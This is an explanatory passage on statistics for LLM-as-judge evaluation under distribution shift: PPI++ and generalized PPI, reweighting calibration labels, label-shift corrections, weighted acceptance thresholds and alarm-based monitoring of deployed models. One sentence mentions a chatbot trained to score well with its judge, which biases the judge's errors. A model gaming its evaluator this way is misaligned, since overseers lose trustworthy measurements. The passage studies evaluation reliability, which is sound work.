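In the earlier example where a chatbot's failure rate fell from 50% to 10%, PPI++ with the old calibration set estimated the new rate at about 30%. If people label 200 random answers from the improved chatbot, PPI++ is right on average again. Its margin of error is about ±3.7 points when judge labels are plentiful, compared with ±4.2 points from the 200 human labels alone.

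The evaluator has to tune λ again. The best value of λ falls from 0.71 to 0.32 because two thirds of the judge's failure marks are now false alarms. Plain PPI keeps λ at 1, and its margin under the variance formula from Chen and colleagues is ±5.6 points, which is wider than the margin from ignoring the judge. Even 50 fresh labels with a tuned λ would give a margin of about ±7 points. That margin is rough, since 50 answers would contain only about five failures, but it is narrow enough to rule out a failure rate of 30%.

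The old labels are still useful for improving the judge's prompt or turning its scores into probabilities. These steps change only f, and the fresh labels correct whatever errors remain. But if the evaluator pools old and new labels to compute the correction, part of the old bias returns.

In selective evaluation, the evaluator can also use a fresh sample to test whether the old acceptance threshold τ still works. She chose τ before seeing the new labels, so one binomial test is enough, and people need to label only accepted verdicts. With 91 accepted verdicts, the threshold passes at 90% agreement and δ = 0.1 if people disagree with at most five. If the true disagreement rate on accepted verdicts is 5%, the threshold will pass about 70% of the time. If the threshold fails, the evaluator can't try a stricter one on the same labels unless she planned both tests in advance.

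A few new labels can be more useful than a larger number of old ones. Afrin and Shihab fitted their formulas for converting scores to probabilities on either 24 labels from an old domain or 16 from the new one. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, which moves every probability towards or away from 0.5. Platt scaling has a second, which can shift them all up or down. The table shows how often, across 448 transfers between domains, each formula gave probabilities that were worse than the judge's raw scores.

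| Formula | Fitted on 24 old labels | Fitted on 16 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

These judges were small and their raw scores were very poor. Even after temperature scaling on the new labels, the mean squared error was about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The new labels mostly reduced the weight that the formula gave to the judges' scores. The labels also came from answer keys and similar rules rather than from people, and 16 labels are too few for a useful confidence interval.

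### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of items has changed, the evaluator can give more weight to calibration items of the kinds that have become more common. Suppose the calibration set has 160 easy items and 40 hard ones, and the new data are half easy and half hard. Each item's weight is its group's share of the new data divided by the group's share of the calibration set, so easy items get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

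Suppose the judge wrongly fails 8 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones, and makes no other errors. Without weights, it appears to overstate the failure rate by 18/200, or 9 points. With weights, the figure is

(8 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/200 = 15 points,

which is the right correction for the new mix.

The estimate is now less precise, because half of it depends on only 40 items. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

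200² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 128.

The 200 old labels therefore give about as much precision as 128 fresh ones, and the margin is 25% wider than it would be with 200 fresh labels. If 90% of the new items were hard, the old labels would give only as much precision as about 49 fresh ones.

Generalized PPI, from Zou and colleagues, combines such weights with a tuned λ. To estimate an average over all n + N items, it uses

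weighted Ȳ + λ [ f̄(all) − weighted f̄(n) ],

where each calibration item has weight 1/π, as in active inference, and f̄(all) is the judge's average over all the items. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise in large samples than the weighted human labels alone. The active inference method of Zrnic and Candès doesn't have this protection, because it has no tuning weight.

The weights depend on which population the evaluator wants to describe. Suppose the social media company from the earlier example checks half of the comments from popular accounts and 5% of the rest, and let π be a comment's chance of being checked. For the failure rate on the whole platform, the weights are 1/π, which is 2 for popular accounts and 20 for the rest. For the unchecked comments, they are (1 − π)/π, or 1 and 19. For the checked comments, the human labels need no weights, but the company can still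 reduce noise by using the judge's labels on all the comments, weighted by π.

As in active inference, every kind of item must have some chance of getting a human label. Zou and colleagues also require that, among items with the same recorded features, this chance doesn't depend on what the label would be. If moderators mainly check comments that users have reported, and the company doesn't record the reports, weights based on account size won't remove the bias.

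When nobody knows π, the evaluator has to estimate it, for instance with a logistic regression that predicts which items have human labels. If the old and new data are separate datasets, she can train a classifier to tell them apart, using equal numbers of items from each. If the classifier gives an old item an 80% chance of being new, that item gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Estimated weights can give more precise estimates than the true weights, because they also correct for chance imbalances in the sample. But the guarantee then depends on the model for π being right.

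In simulations with 50,000 items and labelling probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the generalized PPI intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the predictor was pure noise. Zou and colleagues also tested the method on about 4,500 wines, measuring how well density identifies red wine. They kept the colour labels for 20% of ordinary wines and 30% of highly rated ones. Generalized PPI gave standard errors roughly half as large as those from the weighted labels alone.

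This was an easy test. The predictor was almost perfect, the labelling probabilities were known, and no wine had more than 1.5 times the weight of another. Using a language-model judge to evaluate a chatbot on its new users would probably save far fewer labels.

### New kinds of items

Weighting can't help with items that have no counterpart in the calibration set. Suppose 10% of the new answers are in Swahili and all the old ones are in English. Reweighting the English answers can't show how the judge performs on Swahili. If the weighted estimate of the failure rate on English answers is 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%, before counting sampling error. The evaluator can report that range, limit the claim to English, or have people label some Swahili answers.

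Reweighting can fail even when the effective sample size is high. When Afrin and Shihab reweighted old domains to match new ones, the typical effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. But in the typical case, their classifier separated old questions from new ones perfectly, so the two sets did not overlap. The weights came out almost equal, and weighted Platt scaling had the same average error as the ordinary version, 0.362.

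The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier used word frequencies from only about 40 questions, and with so many words to choose from, it could probably separate any two small sets if tested on its training data. The conclusion is still plausible, since mathematics problems and reading-comprehension questions use different words. In a constructed test where the two sets overlapped, weighting reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did.

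### When only the share of failures has changed

Under label shift, the evaluator can weight the old items by their human labels instead. In the example where failures fell from 50% to 10%, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the new rate. Old failures then get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and old good answers get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

The weights do not improve the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate, but they let the evaluator estimate other quantities, such as the share of the judge's failure marks that people would confirm. In the calibration set, people confirmed 82% of these marks. After weighting, the estimate for the current data is 33%.

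Numerical scores are harder, because the evaluator has to estimate the ratio of each score's new frequency to its old one without any new human scores. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) starts from a guess at these ratios and improves it in stages, using the features of the unlabelled items. An earlier version of the method kept the initial guess. Its estimates still approached the right answer as samples grew, but a bad guess could make them very imprecise. Both versions require every score in the new data to have occurred in the old data too.

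In medicine, it is natural to assume that items with a given human label look the same as before, because a disease causes similar symptoms in different hospitals. The assumption is less natural for a chatbot, because people label an answer after reading it, and a better model may fail in subtler ways.

Afrin and Shihab tested a correction for label shift that needs no new labels but assumes that only the share of correct answers changes. In simulated data where this assumption held, the correction reduced the error from 0.233 to 0.214. On real changes of domain, where the assumption was wrong, it made the probabilities worse than the raw scores in 49% of transfers, compared with 34% for the same Platt formula without the correction.

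### Weighted acceptance thresholds

A similar change can adapt the threshold rules in selective evaluation. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (Yi, Tang and Wang, 2025) uses weights in conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible values for one new outcome. The method compares a possible outcome with the old cases, counting each case in proportion to its weight. The paper's example is the severity of illness among publicly insured patients, for whom few outcomes are available.

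The rule from *Conformal Risk Control* becomes

( weighted loss on the calibration set + w ) / ( total weight + w ) ≤ α,

where w is the new item's weight. Using the largest possible w gives a single threshold that is safe for every item. With α = 5% and no weights, the rule allowed nine accepted errors among 200 items. With the easy and hard weights from before, the weighted errors may add up to at most 0.05 × 202.5 − 2.5, or about 7.6. This allows twelve errors on easy items but only three on hard ones.

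As before, this limits accepted errors as a share of all items, on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee uses a binomial test, which needs an unweighted count of errors. For that test, the evaluator can instead discard calibration items at random to match the new mix. She keeps all 40 hard items and keeps each easy one with probability 0.625/2.5, or one quarter. The remaining 80 or so items are a random sample from the new mix, so she can run the fixed-order test on them. She must do this discarding only once and without looking at the results.

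This uses up more labels than weighting, which left the equivalent of 128. Both approaches are exact only if the weights are exact. Under label shift, a new item's weight depends on its human label, which is unknown, so Yi and colleagues try each possible label with its own weight. For a yes-or-no label, the evaluator can use the larger of the two weights.

Yi and colleagues also describe methods that don't need to know how the data changed. One chooses a threshold whose guarantee holds for every distribution within a fixed distance of the old data. Another adjusts the threshold as new outcomes arrive, so that the error rate matches its target over a long period. Yi and colleagues warn that methods for such broad changes may produce wide prediction sets. For a judge, the equivalent would be a lower acceptance rate.

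### What unlabelled data can test

Afrin and Shihab prove that old labels and unlabelled new data can't guarantee a correct result without further assumptions. Suppose all the new answers look identical and get the same judge score. In one case a quarter of them are correct, and in another three quarters are. The evaluator sees the same data in both cases, so she has to give the same estimate, and it will be at least 25 percentage points off in at least one of them.

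Unlabelled data can still rule out some assumptions.

| Assumption | Test without new human labels |
|---|---|
| The judge gives the same verdicts as before | Run it again on the old items |
| The calibration set covers every kind of new item | Compare the recorded features of old and new items |
| Failures and good answers look the same as before | Compare the distributions of judge scores, which can only disprove it |
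| People would label similar items as they did before | None |
| The judge's errors on similar items are the same as before | None, if the evaluated model is new |

For the third row, suppose the judge gives low, medium or high scores, and in the calibration set 20% of the failures and 20% of the good answers got a medium score. If only the share of failures had changed, 20% of the new answers would still get a medium score. If 40% do, something else has changed. But finding 20% doesn't confirm the assumption, since other changes could produce the same result.

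New human labels can test the last two rows, but this is rarely the best use of them. For the chatbot judge, f − Y has a variance of 0.1336. With 200 old labels and 200 new ones, the judge's mean error would have to change by at least 10 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with unlimited new labels, the change would have to be about 7 points, because there are only 200 old ones. If she instead used the 200 new labels in PPI++, she would get an interval of about ±4.4 points without assuming that anything had stayed the same.

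Afrin and Shihab reached a similar conclusion about their own test based on accuracy gaps. In simulations based on their data, the test detected none of the harmful cases with 256 labels per domain and 13% with 1,024.

### Bounds on how far the judge's error has moved

An evaluator who can't get new labels can state how much change there could be with her conclusion still holding. Using PPI++, she estimated the chatbot's failure rate at 21.0%, with the upper end of the interval at 25.4%. If the mean of Y − λf might have risen by as much as b points since calibration, she adds b to the upper end. Her claim that the failure rate is below 28% therefore holds for a rise of up to 2.6 points.

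Whether 2.6 points is a lot depends on how far judges' errors move in practice. The same quantity would have moved by about 11 points between the two models in Fiedler's biology test, at the chatbot's λ. An evaluator who has labelled answers from several earlier models can measure the past changes and set b at least as large as the largest one. This still assumes that the next change won't exceed b, and neither α nor δ covers the chance that it will.

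She can also put bounds on the judge's two error rates, as in the maximum-likelihood method described earlier, but the bounds must hold for the new data. Suppose the judge marks 27% of answers as failures, and she assumes only that q₁ is between 0.80 and 0.95 and q₀ is between 0.70 and 0.90. The failure rate could then be from 0 to 24%.

Another approach treats the change itself as random. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, use a model in which many small parts of the data become more or less common at random. Each part is defined by the outcome as well as the item's features, so both the mix and the relation between items and outcomes can change. An average from n old labels then has a variance of about

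(1/n + δ_s²) × Var(Y),

where δ_s measures the size of the shift and has nothing to do with the error level δ. More old labels shrink only the first term.

To estimate δ_s, the evaluator compares the averages of many recorded features in the old and new data. Zhang and Rothenhäusler did this with sales records from ten stores. The differences between stores roughly followed a normal distribution, but they were larger than random sampling would produce.

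Suppose there are 200 old labels and 2,000 new answers, and the variance of these differences is twice what sampling alone would give. Then δ_s² is 1/200 + 1/2,000, or 0.0055. The 200 old labels are only as informative as about 95 fresh ones, and even an unlimited number would be only as informative as about 182. The same calculation for the judge's errors widens the chatbot's plain PPI margin from ±5.4 points to about ±7.6.

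The wider interval is valid only if the judge's errors drift as randomly as the recorded features do, which the evaluator can't check without human labels. This assumption doesn't hold for a chatbot that its developer trained to score well with the judge, because such training pushes the judge's errors in one direction.

### Monitoring with an alarm

For a system that stays in use, the evaluator can keep sending a small random sample to people and stop relying on the system when its error rate has clearly risen. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use PPI++ to do this with fewer human labels:

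1. Before deployment, estimate the system's normal error rate and compute an upper bound on it.
2. At each step, have people label one random item, and have another model label that item and 15 others. Combine them with PPI++, taking λ from the previous 60 steps.
3. Average the estimates from all steps so far, and compute a lower bound that stays valid however long the monitoring lasts.
4. Raise the alarm if this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

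Because λ comes only from earlier steps, each new estimate remains unbiased. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error levels of the two bounds, however inaccurate the labelling model is. In most experiments this sum was 25%, which is a high limit for an alarm that might take a product offline.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, as it answered benchmark questions, using the answer keys in place of human labels. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only the true labels. This cut the delay from 250 steps to about 220, a modest gain for 15 extra model labels per step.

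The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tuning λ instead of fixing it at 1 made the alarm come 11 steps earlier with GPT-4.1 and 19 steps earlier with the Qwen model. In a separate experiment on images with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with PPI++ and step 800 with true labels alone. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

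For a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day, this design would take about 62 human labels a day, and a delay of 220 steps would be three and a half days. The delay could be much longer for a system that had worked well for a long time, because the alarm depends on the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 500 steps to reach 10%, and the lower bound takes longer still. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief spikes. An evaluator who needs a faster response can restart the average every month, provided she divides the allowed chance of a false alarm among the months.

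The same method can monitor a judge that accepts some verdicts and declines others. Here an error is an accepted verdict that a person disagrees with, and a second judge can predict which accepted verdicts are errors. People have to check a random sample of all accepted verdicts, including those where the judge is most confident.
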